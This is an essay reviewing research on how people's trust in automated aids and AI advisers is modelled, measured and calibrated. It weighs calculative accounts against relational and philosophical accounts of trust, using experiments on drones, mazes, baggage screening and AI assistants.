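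Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission, with help from four drones whose threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. To predict one person's trust, the model used the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings, and one fresh rating every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model. The comparison somewhat favours Guo and Yang's model, because they had modified Lee and Moray's to use only the drones' record.

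### Do failures count for more?

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of single successes and failures more directly. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and then gave them 40 trials in which they had to pick out a picture they had seen from a pair. Each person chose alone, saw a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, chose again, learned whether the final answer was correct, and rated their trust on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The average changes in trust were:

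| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust about three times as much as good advice raised it. I don't think this shows that people overreact to failures, although it is often interpreted that way.

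The asymmetry could arise even if users don't overreact to failures. A user who counts successes and failures equally will still lose more trust after a failure than she gains after a success whenever her trust is above one half, because the failure surprises her more. In the counting model with equal weights, the ratio of the loss to the gain is trust/(1 − trust), which is 3 when trust is 0.75.

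The fitted weights are better evidence because they separate surprise from overweighting. Guo and Yang found that w_f was larger than wₛ for most people. The final ratings in the picture experiment also suggest that failures counted more than successes. After 40 trials, trust averaged 57, 74 and 82 with aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If trust had settled by then, the long-run formula would imply that a failure counted between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success. That assumes a rating of 74 means a 74% chance of being right, which is doubtful because the scale runs from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely."

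Yang and colleagues conclude that people are rational only to a certain extent, mainly because of two other patterns in the table. Trust fell more after bad advice when the person's final answer was wrong (−5.0) than when the person had ignored the advice and got the answer right (−3.7), although the aid had made the same mistake. Trust also rose more after good advice when the person's first answer was wrong (+1.9) than when it was already right (+1.2).

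Neither pattern is clearly irrational. The people who followed bad advice may have trusted the aid more at that moment than those who ignored it, in which case its failure should have surprised them more. An aid that agrees with a correct answer has not helped anyone, so if people were rating how useful the aid was to them rather than how accurate it was, they were right to give it more credit for correcting a mistake. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which also collects a rating after every decision, explicitly asks users how much they trust the AI to help them with the task. In Coleman's terms, such a rating mixes p with G.

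### People whose trust moves differently

Averages also hide people who barely respond to the record. Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants into three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust to the drones' performance and gradually settled down, "oscillators" swung widely throughout, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust regardless of performance. The first label makes that group sound a little more rational than the sorting shows, because the sorting used each person's average trust and how well the model predicted their ratings, and being a Bayesian decision maker more or less means fitting the model.

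Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three groups in a larger experiment, in which 130 people used a threat detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without checking the images themselves. They also tended to score higher on neuroticism and to expect less of the technology beforehand. A decision tree based on seven personal characteristics predicted people's groups with 70% accuracy. But Chung and Yang had measured 28 characteristics, and at the usual significance threshold one or two would differ between groups by chance, so the list of seven needs another test.

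The detector in this experiment also shows how little one trust rating can convey. In the 62% condition, it gave 44 "danger" alerts in 100 trials, of which 8 were right, and 56 "clear" messages, of which 54 were right. A user should have believed nearly every "clear" message and doubted most alerts. In the 70% condition, two thirds of the alerts were right but only three quarters of the "clear" messages were. Threats were five times as common in this condition, which made the detector more reliable overall but its "clear" messages less reliable. A person who tracked only the overall success rate would have wrongly concluded that the "clear" messages had become more reliable too. A model with one pair of totals can't give a separate p for each type of message.

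### Predicting reliance without trust

Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues left trust out of their model in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*. Their participants searched aerial images for a target and chose between help from an automated assistant, which pointed to a location at once but was right only 70% of the time, and help from a "commander", which was always right but took five seconds to respond. Before choosing, people saw how old the assistant's data were, how many sensors it had, or both. They had to learn from experience that the assistant failed if it had only one sensor or its data were more than 24 hours old.

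The model uses instance-based learning, which assumes that people decide by recalling similar past cases. It stores each trial as a memory of the cues, the choice, whether the help was reliable and how long the search took. Each memory has an activation of

log(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …)

where each t is the time since the model stored or used that memory, so recent and frequently used memories are stronger. When a new trial begins, the model averages the search times in its memories for each kind of help, giving more weight to memories that are strong and whose cues resemble the present ones. It then picks the option with the shorter expected time.

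Blaha and colleagues gave the model three memories to start with, in which a search took 3 seconds with a working assistant, 15 with a failed one and 8 with the commander. Compared with the commander, the assistant saves 5 seconds if it works and loses 7 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice when its chance of working is above 7/12, or about 58%. The model never calculates this threshold, but its averages lead it towards the same choices.

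The model matched the behaviour of 16 people fairly well. The assistant was reliable about as often when the model chose it as when people did. When only one cue was available, the model passed up a working assistant more often than people did, perhaps because people had carried over what they learned in other conditions. Both the people and the model overestimated the assistant's reliability. The match is more impressive because the researchers used the default settings of their modelling software rather than tuning them to the data, although the sample was small.

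Unlike the trust models above, this one includes a payoff, measured in seconds, and treats choice as a comparison of expected payoffs. It therefore supports the behavioural reading of the calculative account, though not the conscious one, at least for a task where only time matters. It also gives some support to Williamson's view that explanations of this kind don't need the word "trust".

### Learning about AI advisers

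Recent experiments with AI advisers compare people's learning with Bayes' rule step by step. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI assistant scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of 30 trials, a participant chose whether to answer or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

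How much a person should revise her estimate of an aid's accuracy depends on how firm her initial opinion was, so before each task the researchers asked what she would believe after one correct or one incorrect answer. Someone who starts at 60% and says that a correct answer would raise her estimate to 64% is giving her initial opinion the weight of nine observations. Bayes' rule then determines how much she should revise her estimate after each answer. On average, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as their initial answers implied.

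Opinions also carried over between tasks. A person who ended one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI began the next with 3 to 4 points more. Biswas and colleagues count this as a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict, since participants thought they were dealing with one system, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. They could not have known that the researchers had set the three accuracy levels independently.

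The results supported the earlier finding about self-confidence. With both measures in the same analysis, a 10-point increase in belief in the AI raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21%, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change after feedback. Among those that did change, the average response was about 95% of the Bayesian step, compared with 49% in the full data. People were more likely to change their estimate when the AI's result was further from what they had expected. So learning looked slow because the typical participant usually left the slider where it was and occasionally moved it by roughly the right amount, rather than moving it by half the right amount each time.

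That doesn't make her a good Bayesian, as the researchers stress, because selecting only the reports that moved is bound to make people look more responsive. An unmoved slider also doesn't prove that she learned nothing. If someone believes the AI is right 70% of the time and holds that opinion with the weight of ten observations, a correct answer should add less than 3 points, and many people wouldn't bother to report so small a change. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found no updating in an even larger share of observations, 78.6%, but it studied how AI recommendations change people's beliefs about the question at hand, where people often have little to change because the AI already agrees with them. Given how accurate the people and the AI were, one of the paper's models predicts no updating in 55.7% to 85% of cases.

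### What a good fit shows

When a model predicts trust ratings from counts of an aid's successes and failures, it shows that trust tracks performance, but not that people weigh gains and losses, because the model includes neither. Given the same record and weights, it would make the same prediction for an airport screener as for someone sorting holiday photos. Very different mathematics can also describe changing ratings. *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (2025) uses the equations of quantum random walks and reports promising results. A defender of the relational account can also accept that trust tracks performance, since people influenced by their roles and colleagues can still notice when an aid keeps failing.

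The stakes could still be hidden in the weight that people give to failures. Guo and Yang's long-run formula can be rewritten as

trust/(1 − trust) = (r × wₛ)/((1 − r) × w_f)

Suppose that people weight failures in proportion to the losses they cause, so that w_f/wₛ equals L/G. Trust then settles above one half exactly when r/(1 − r) is greater than L/G, which is Coleman's condition with r in place of p. On this reading, the apparent bias against failures would be a rough way of taking the stakes into account. But people might also give failures extra weight simply because they are more memorable, whatever the loss. Fitting the model to ratings collected under one set of rewards can't distinguish these explanations, so an experimenter has to keep the aid's record the same and change the loss from a mistake.

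## Whether users follow the calculation

### Paying people to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which online workers had to find the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI usually suggested the correct one. In the study that varied pay, 114 people did half of their mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and the other half for 50 cents. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents.

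The researchers tried to keep trust from changing with the pay. They called the system only "the AI", didn't tell participants how accurate it was, and gave no feedback after the practice mazes. If this worked, people relied on the AI less when the bonus was 50 cents, even though they trusted it no less. Similarly, a screener whose opinion of her software stays the same should rely on it less when the loss from a miss goes up. However, every participant experienced both bonuses, which probably made the difference hard to ignore. People who knew of only one bonus might have responded less to its size.

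A rough calculation shows how much checking each bonus justified. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a careful check would catch every mistake, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 20 percentage points. That is worth 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. The basic pay was $4 for about 20 minutes, so 10 cents pays for 30 seconds of work and 0.2 cents for about half a second. A worker interested only in money should therefore have made a quick check for the high bonus and none for the low one.

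Money can't have been participants' only reason to check the suggestions. Three of the five studies offered no bonus for correct answers, and people still rejected wrong suggestions, especially when the mistakes were easy to spot. A few participants said they enjoyed the mazes, and enjoyment can count as a gain under the calculative account. Others may have felt they should do the job properly once they had accepted it. That motive is harder to assign to either account, because it is as much a norm as a preference.

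### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people do a task themselves or check the AI's answer when the benefit is worth the effort, and otherwise accept whatever the AI suggests. To test this, they asked participants to solve mazes with an AI's help, and varied the size of the mazes and the explanation that came with each suggestion. Some participants saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and others had to read it as a list of directions. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

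| What changed | Size of maze | Acceptance of wrong suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze grew, with no explanation | 10 × 10 to 25 × 25 | Rose |
| Highlighted route instead of no explanation | 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 | No clear change |
| Highlighted route instead of no explanation | 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Written directions instead of highlighted route | 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 | Rose |
| Route turned blue after it crossed a wall | 50 × 50 | Fell to zero |
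| Bonus grew from 1 cent to 50 cents | 50 × 50 | Fell |

Most of these results fit the theory. Following the AI's route through a small maze takes about as much work as finding one's own, so the highlighting saves little effort there, but it saves a lot in the largest maze. Written directions were so tedious to check that people did no better with them than with no explanation. The result with the blue route comes from only 15 people, and it is almost self-evident, since hardly anyone will accept an answer they can see is wrong.

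One of the researchers' predictions was that the highlighted route would reduce overreliance in the 25 × 25 mazes. It didn't, and they suggested that those mazes may not have been hard enough. They may be right, but a theory is difficult to refute if its defenders can decide what counts as hard enough after they see the results.

Their last study helps with this problem because it measured the effort in credits. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between doing a maze for 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and doing it for fewer credits with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower reward after each choice to find the amount at which a person was indifferent between the two. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in the 25 × 25 mazes than in the 10 × 10 ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. The exact amounts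 deserve less weight than the direction because, under the published updating formula, the reward for someone who kept choosing the explanation would fall from 50 credits to 25 and then rise to 37.5, when it should have kept falling.

People were thus willing to pay for highlighting in the 25 × 25 mazes, where it had not made them noticeably better at rejecting wrong answers. They may have been paying to save effort rather than to avoid mistakes. That is still a calculation, but it would disappoint a designer who hoped explanations would make people more careful.

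### When ignoring false alarms makes sense

In a 2014 experiment, people seemed to ignore an aid's errors altogether. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, had 60 students operate a simulated mine. Students earned 3 minerals per second by keeping the mouse inside a moving box, and they could switch to a hidden window to see whether a cart was full. Sending off a full cart earned 100 minerals, and sending off an empty one lost 50. The aid chimed when it detected a full cart.

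Each student used one of four aids. All four were equally good at telling full carts from empty ones, but some chimed more readily than others. The aid that chimed least readily detected 67% of the full carts and gave false alarms for 3% of the empty ones, while the aid that chimed most readily detected 91% and gave false alarms for 15%. Students responded to about 97% of the chimes whichever aid they had, so those whose aids chimed more often made more checks after chimes. The number of checks they made without a chime did not differ detectably between the aids. Zuniga and colleagues conclude that the students attended only to the alarm rate.

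The students' best policy was to respond to every chime, so this result isn't clear evidence that they failed to calculate. If a look at the cart took two seconds, it lost them 6 minerals, and a full cart earned 100, so looking was worthwhile whenever the chance of a full cart was above 6%. Every aid's chimes were right more than half the time. The researchers themselves attribute the result to the lack of any real penalty for checking.

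The students' response to silence is harder to defend. If half of the carts were full, the chance of a full cart when the aid was silent would be about 10% with the least cautious aid and about 25% with the most cautious one. Students with the most cautious aid should therefore have checked more often when it was silent. But nobody told them when the aid missed a cart, so they may not have known they had a reason to check more. With about 15 students per aid, a modest difference could also easily have gone undetected.

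### How far aided decisions fall short

The maze studies show whether reliance rises or falls when the stakes or the effort change. To find out whether it changes enough, researchers have to work out what the best possible user would have achieved.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, did this for people who made yes-or-no judgements with help from aids that were right 93% of the time. The usual measure in such tasks is sensitivity, or d′, which is the distance between the bell curves for signal and noise in standard deviations. If two sources make independent errors and both report how strong their evidence is, an ideal decision maker who combines them can reach

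d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

A person with a sensitivity of 2 and an aid with a sensitivity of 3 could reach a combined sensitivity of 3.6. An aid that gives only a yes or a no conveys less information, so the best possible result is lower. Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with seven models of joint decision making to find out why aided performance often falls below the ideal.

The shortfall appears in more than one laboratory task. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated it with simulated security screening. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), aided performance was closest to the least efficient models the researchers tested. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, used an aid with a sensitivity of 3 that also reported its certainty,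 and the results again approached those of the least efficient models.

The most informative of these experiments is *Leaving money on the table*, which varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Its 127 participants fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they could have gained the most from the aid. The paper's explanation is that people don't increase their dependence on an aid enough when the aid gets better or the task gets harder.

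The baggage example shows how much loss this kind of sluggishness can cause. Suppose that after each message from the software, the screener shifts her threshold only part of the way from where it would be without the software to where it should be. As before, a search counts as 1 unit of loss, a missed threat counts as 100, and her errors are unrelated to the software's. The table gives the airport's loss per 10,000 bags with the original software and with a better version that flags 99% of threats and 1% of harmless bags.

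| What the screener does | Original software | Better software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the software | 4,480 | 4,480 |
| Shifts her threshold a quarter of the way | 3,090 | 1,890 |
| Shifts it halfway | 2,280 | 820 |
| Shifts it all the way | 1,800 | 480 |
| Follows the software without looking | 2,670 | 500 |

With the original software, a screener who shifts her threshold halfway still gets most of the available benefit and does better than she would by following the software blindly. With the better software, the same habit makes her do considerably worse than she would by following it blindly. People could therefore produce the pattern in *Leaving money on the table* by continuing to adjust by too small a fraction as aids improve, even if they don't become more stubborn.

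Professionals don't seem to follow the calculation either. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared certified screeners with novices, some of whom had a diagnostic aid. The screeners were much better at detection (2.31 against 1.32 on the study's measure), but only the novices improved with the aid. Experts have less to gain than beginners, but by the formula above they should gain something unless they and the aid miss the same things. The difference between the two groups' improvements was not quite statistically significant, so it may be smaller than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated the two as independent when both came partly from the same evidence.

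People respond to reliability when it is easy to track. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* asked participants to sort shapes with automated cues. The cues' reliability affected performance when it stayed the same throughout a block of trials. When the researchers mixed reliable and unreliable cues at random, overall reliability mattered less and the accuracy of the individual cue mattered more. When reliability was constant, correct cues helped people with difficult shapes but did not make their decisions more efficient by the study's measure.

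### The same reliability in different words

An aid that succeeds 75% of the time fails 25% of the time, so a user who calculates should rely on it equally under either description. If the wording changed her reliance, that would be unusually clear evidence against the behavioural reading of the calculative account, because the probabilities and the stakes would be the same.

In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in a driving simulator. Thirty people each took 16 drives through fog in an automated car. As the car approached an intersection, the system reported whether it had detected an obstacle and advised the driver to brake or go straight. The driver then had seven seconds to choose. The system was always right for one group, right 75% of the time for another, and right 50% of the time for the third. Before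 each drive, a message described the system by either its chance of success or its chance of failure. The 75% group, for example, read that it had a "relatively high" chance of success or a "relatively low" chance of failure.

The wording did not significantly affect trust (p = 0.092). On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.47 after the positive messages and 3.56 after the negative ones, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one expected. Reliability had a much larger effect. Trust averaged 4.05 for the most reliable system, 3.40 for the middle one and 3.09 for the least reliable.

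The experiment also found no effect of wording on how often people followed the advice, but it was a poor test of this because participants could see the road for themselves. The three groups followed 100%, 76% and 52% of the advice, which is almost exactly how often the advice was right, and 98% of the drives ended successfully. Most participants were probably judging the scene themselves and agreeing with the system when it was correct, so a message about its reliability could hardly change what they did. The wording might matter more in thicker fog.

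### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

A baggage screener can follow her software on the right number of bags but on the wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates errors in how often people follow an AI from errors in which cases they follow it. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, so agreement alone doesn't count.

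Suppose the screener and the software disagree about 100 bags, so that exactly one of them is right about each. Sixty bags contain laptops, and the software is right about 90% of those. The other forty contain food, and the software is right about only 20%. The best policy is to follow it on laptops and overrule it on food. The screener actually follows it on 45 of the laptop bags and 25 of the food bags, without any knack for picking the right ones within each kind. The expected number of correct decisions is:

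| Policy | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Always use her own judgement | 38 |
| Always follow the software | 62 |
| Follow it on laptops and overrule it on food | 86 |
| Follow it on the 70 bags where it is most likely to be right | 80 |
| What she actually does | 59 |

She should follow the software on 60 bags but follows it on 70, so she over-relies on it. If she had chosen those 70 bags as well as possible, she would have made 80 correct decisions, only 6 fewer than under the best policy. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall reliance loss. The remaining 21 mistakes come from following the software on the wrong bags, which they call discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide both losses by the most that anyone could gain from combining the two judgements, which here is 86 − 62, or 24.

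A manager who noticed only that the screener accepts too many of the software's wrong answers might tell her to trust it less. If she followed it on 60 bags instead of 70, without getting better at choosing which ones, she would make about 56 correct decisions instead of 59. She would do much better if someone told her about the food.

A similar result came from one of the three experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, in which Bansal and colleagues asked people to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues also found over-reliance, but it lowered performance very little. Nearly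 all of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, and people achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

Another experiment shows why researchers need to calculate the benchmark before judging users. Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was much better at the task. Even an ideal user would have gained hardly anything by adding their own opinion, so always following the AI was close to the best policy. People did better when they saw the AI's accuracy than when they saw a heatmap of the text. Their reliance loss was about the same in both cases, but their discrimination loss was lower when they saw the accuracy.

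Guo and colleagues set a demanding benchmark in their main analysis, because they estimated the ideal user's performance from the same data they used to score it. When every question is different, that ideal user in effect knows which answers were right. Some of the discrimination loss may therefore be bad luck that no real person could have avoided. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with a more cautious benchmark, which groups similar cases together. The experiments date from 2019 to 2021, before most people had used an AI chatbot, so people may now accept advice at different rates.

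Discrimination loss is weak evidence against the calculative account, because a person who follows the AI on the wrong questions may be calculating as well as she can from poor estimates of where it is likely to fail. But the measure uses only people's choices, so the loss would be the same for someone who knew the AI was more likely to be right and overruled it anyway.

### Knowing that the aid is better

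Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce call these two failures appraisal errors and intent errors. People make an appraisal error when they misjudge whether the aid or their own effort will do better, and an intent error when they knowingly choose the worse option. A screener who misses more knives than the software but thinks she misses fewer makes an appraisal error if she overrules it. If she has seen and accepted the figures but still overrules it, she makes an intent error.

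Appraisal errors are consistent with Coleman's condition as a description of how people choose. The screener has compared p/(1 − p) with L/G but used the wrong p, so accurate information should correct her. An intent error is a harder case because she has the right numbers and acts against them, so telling her the numbers again won't help.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system made people's confidence in its reliability more accurate but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. This may reflect an intent error, but the result could also depend on how people rated their own accuracy. A person who accepts that a system is right 80% of the time but believes that she is right 85% of the time should, by her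 own estimates, ignore it. To identify an intent error, a researcher has to know how accurate the person thinks she is as well as how accurate she thinks the aid is.

In their 2026 experiment with an AI assistant, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju measured users' belief in the AI and in themselves. If a correct answer is worth the same whoever gives it, a calculating user should switch from herself to the AI once her belief in it exceeds her belief in herself. At the rate they measured, a 20-point increase in belief in the AI would take a user from letting it answer half the time to letting it answer only about 59% of the time, well short of a complete switch. Some of the gap surely comes from error in the reported beliefs, since a person who sets a slider to 60 may believe something nearer 70, and such errors make any relationship look weaker. I doubt that these errors explain the whole gap, but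 the experiment can't establish whether they do.

The remaining experiment in the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and then to predict whether it would happen. A person who calculates would predict re-arrest whenever her estimate exceeded some fixed threshold, but no fixed rule connected people's estimates to their predictions. They were also better at estimating probabilities than at making predictions. Apparently they didn't use some of what they knew when they made their predictions, though not necessarily because they were reluctant to follow the AI.

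### The effort defence

Defenders of the calculative account can reply that the benchmark leaves out the user's effort. Attention is limited, and a person who uses it on one decision has less for the next. If finding the best choice takes more effort than the improvement is worth, she is right to settle for a worse one. Kirlik's autopilot, which took a long time to set up, is a good example. The maze experiments are better evidence, since people checked more when checking was easier or paid more.

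But those experiments mostly concern accepting bad advice, which saves effort but reduces accuracy. In the experiments on accurate aids, people failed to take good advice, even though following an aid that is nearly always right takes less work than examining a difficult image and produces fewer mistakes. The screener who shifts her threshold a quarter of the way examines every bag, yet the airport loses more than it would if she just followed the software. Saving effort can't be her reason. *Leaving money on the table* found the largest shortfall with the most reliable aid and the hardest task, so the defence fails in the cases with the greatest losses.

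A defender of the calculative account could argue that it takes effort to learn how good an aid is and how much weight to give it, and that in a short experiment with little at stake, people may reasonably stop before they get it right. This version is at least testable, since it implies that disuse should shrink if the experimenter states the aid's accuracy, allows more practice or raises the pay. The maze study with two bonuses shows that pay can reduce overreliance. A similar study of disuse would keep the aid and the task the same and increase the reward for a correct answer fiftyfold.

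Or perhaps people enjoy making the judgement themselves and will accept some mistakes to do so. That is plausible, especially for a student who has set aside the next half hour for the study. But if every unexplained choice counts as proof of a hidden burden or pleasure, no choice could show that the account is wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the burden or pleasure separately, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did for explanations. For example, researchers could ask people how much pay they would give up to decide for themselves, and then check whether that amount is at least as large as what they lose by ignoring the aid.

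Effort doesn't obviously explain why, in McCarley's experiment, teams of a person and an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people. Considering a partner's opinion is presumably no easier than considering a machine's, and it is probably slower if the partners have to discuss it. The aid also reported its certainty, so the difference wasn't simply due to a lack of that information. Two people can adjust to each other, whereas an aid of this kind can't adjust to its user, and this might be enough to explain the difference. Alternatively, people may give an opinion more weight because it comes from a human partner, regardless of its accuracy.

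## Trust as a social relation

The relational account predicts that a partnership itself affects what people do, for example by leading them to give a partner's opinion more weight because it comes from a person, whatever its accuracy. Its supporters disagree about which social tie matters most. Some emphasise group membership and others emphasise two people's shared history, while many philosophers emphasise one person's goodwill toward another. The choice matters for automated aids because a scanner can have a history with its user but can't feel goodwill toward her.

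### Group, history and goodwill

Kramer's 1999 review defines trust in terms compatible with both calculative and relational accounts. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* quotes part of the definition, "a state of perceived vulnerability or risk". The relational models that Kramer discusses add an orientation toward other people and the group as a whole. The psychologist Tom Tyler applied this idea to people in authority. In his view, employees judge a manager partly by whether she treats them fairly and with respect, because her treatment shows them where they stand in the group.

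A screener whose trust is relational searches flagged bags because that is how her team works, and she would do so even when she expected to gain nothing by it. She might also distrust accurate software if management had brought it in without consulting anyone. She can trust or distrust the software without believing anything about its motives.

Roy Lewicki and Barbara Bunker described how trust at work can change in kind as a relationship develops. At first, each party keeps its commitments because it would lose too much by breaking them. Later, they know each other well enough to predict what the other will do. A few come to identify with each other's aims so closely that one can act on the other's behalf. On this model, the calculative account describes the start of a relationship and becomes less accurate as the relationship matures. A screener can get to know her software, and after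 a month she may have learned that it confuses umbrella ribs with blades, but she can't come to share aims with it because it has none.

Al-Natour, Benbasat and Cenfetelli (2022), in *Designing Caring and Informative Decision Aids to Increase Trust*, describe an earlier study by Wang and Benbasat that compared people's reasons for trusting online decision aids. Calculative reasons and a general disposition to trust had some effect, but knowledge of the aid and experience of interacting with it had much larger effects. This fits Lewicki and Bunker's model but doesn't count against Coleman's, because Wang and Benbasat's calculative reasons covered only the costs and benefits of the aid behaving in an untrustworthy way. A user who has learned how an aid behaves also has a better estimate of p, the chance that its message is right, and would use that estimate in any calculation.

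The philosophical version of the relational account begins with the difference between trusting people and relying on them. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust*, imagines shoppers who learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food at the local shop. They may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they can count on new security guards to frighten poisoners away. They still rely on the other customers, but they no longer trust them, because they are relying on fear instead of goodwill. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, also relied on him without trusting him. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down.

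As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepting vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will, or lack of goodwill. Unlike Coleman's condition, this definition does not require people to compare anything, because they can trust without being aware of it. It also does not require them to trust in order to gain something, even if they do gain.

Goodwill alone isn't enough, either. Baier thinks a trusted person usually has some discretion over how to look after what others have left in her care, and that this discretion has limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind her intentions.

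Richard Holton distinguished trust from reliance by the attitude of the person who trusts. When I trust you to do something, I am ready to feel betrayed if you don't do it and grateful if you do. Karen Jones added a condition about what I expect of you. In a passage that Hatherley quotes in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, she describes trust as optimism about another person's goodwill, together with a confident expectation that the thought of my counting on them will move them to act.

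*Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (Pettit 2004) gives this idea a more strategic form. I show you that I am relying on you because I expect this to strengthen your motive to prove reliable, perhaps by appealing to your desire for my good opinion. In Coleman's terms, placing the bet raises p, the probability that you prove trustworthy. A calculating person could use this effect, so an account of trust can include the other person's responsiveness and still be calculative.

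### The objection that aids have no motives

In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) argues that people shouldn't talk about trusting AI. He was responding to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had said that the technology itself, among other things, should be trustworthy. Ryan considers rational, affective and normative accounts of trust. On all three, for A to trust B, A must have confidence in B, believe that B is competent, and be vulnerable to what B does. Ryan accepts that these conditions can all be met when B is an AI system. The rational account requires nothing more, but the affective account also requires B to act out of goodwill toward A, and the normative account requires B to have a commitment to A.

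His argument, which Hatherley makes in much the same form about diagnostic systems, goes roughly like this:

1. Trusting someone is more than relying on them. The person who trusts counts on the other party's goodwill, or on a commitment that the other party ought to honour.
2. Only something that can feel can have goodwill. Only something that people can properly blame can have a commitment.
3. An AI system feels nothing, and it makes no sense to blame it.
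4. So people can rely on an AI system but can't trust it.

The rational account survives steps 2 and 3, but Ryan says that it describes reliance, not trust. The argument therefore depends on step 1, which is supported mostly by examples. Hatherley describes a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month. He has good evidence and a lot at stake, and his plan may well satisfy Coleman's condition, but few people would say that he trusts her to go out. Ryan uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behavior, but he couldn't betray them if they know the reason for it.

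Ryan also borrows a seemingly weaker argument from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. People sometimes trust those with a poor record, such as when they sign a peace treaty with a government that broke the last one. But Coleman's condition doesn't require a good record. If a country would gain three times as much from a lasting peace as it would lose from another betrayal, it should sign whenever the chance that the peace will last is above 25%.

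O'Neill's other observation, which is more useful for research on aids, is that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable something is but need not agree about whether to trust it. The "disbelievers" in Guo and Yang's experiment reported very low trust in the drones regardless of how well the drones performed. Either these people judged reliability badly or their ratings expressed something else, and a single trust scale can't distinguish between these explanations.

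Hatherley compares trusting an AI system with trusting the sun to rise. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody built the sun for a purpose it might fail to serve. He also quotes Russell Hardin, who thought he might come to depend heavily on a machine designed to find out what was good for him and pursue it, but that this would not be trust in the usual sense. Hardin's encapsulated-interest theory is calculative, and the objection counts against any theory that makes trust depend on the trustee's motives, so it doesn't favour either account.

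The view of trust as a social relation also concerns whether trust in an aid is possible, rather than whether it is well founded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust similarly distinguishes justified trust from plausible trust, meaning that the conditions trust needs exist. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports that some philosophers regard trust in artefacts as a category mistake, and that speaking of reliance instead would avoid this problem.

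Under Lee and See's definition, trusting a scanner is not a mistake, because a screener can expect it to help her achieve her goals without supposing that it cares about them. To that extent the dispute is about the word "trust", as it was with Williamson. But Ryan also worries that calling software trustworthy makes it easier for manufacturers to avoid blame. If a car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making software, he thinks the manufacturer should not be able to excuse itself by pointing to the software's autonomy.

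### Treating software as a partner

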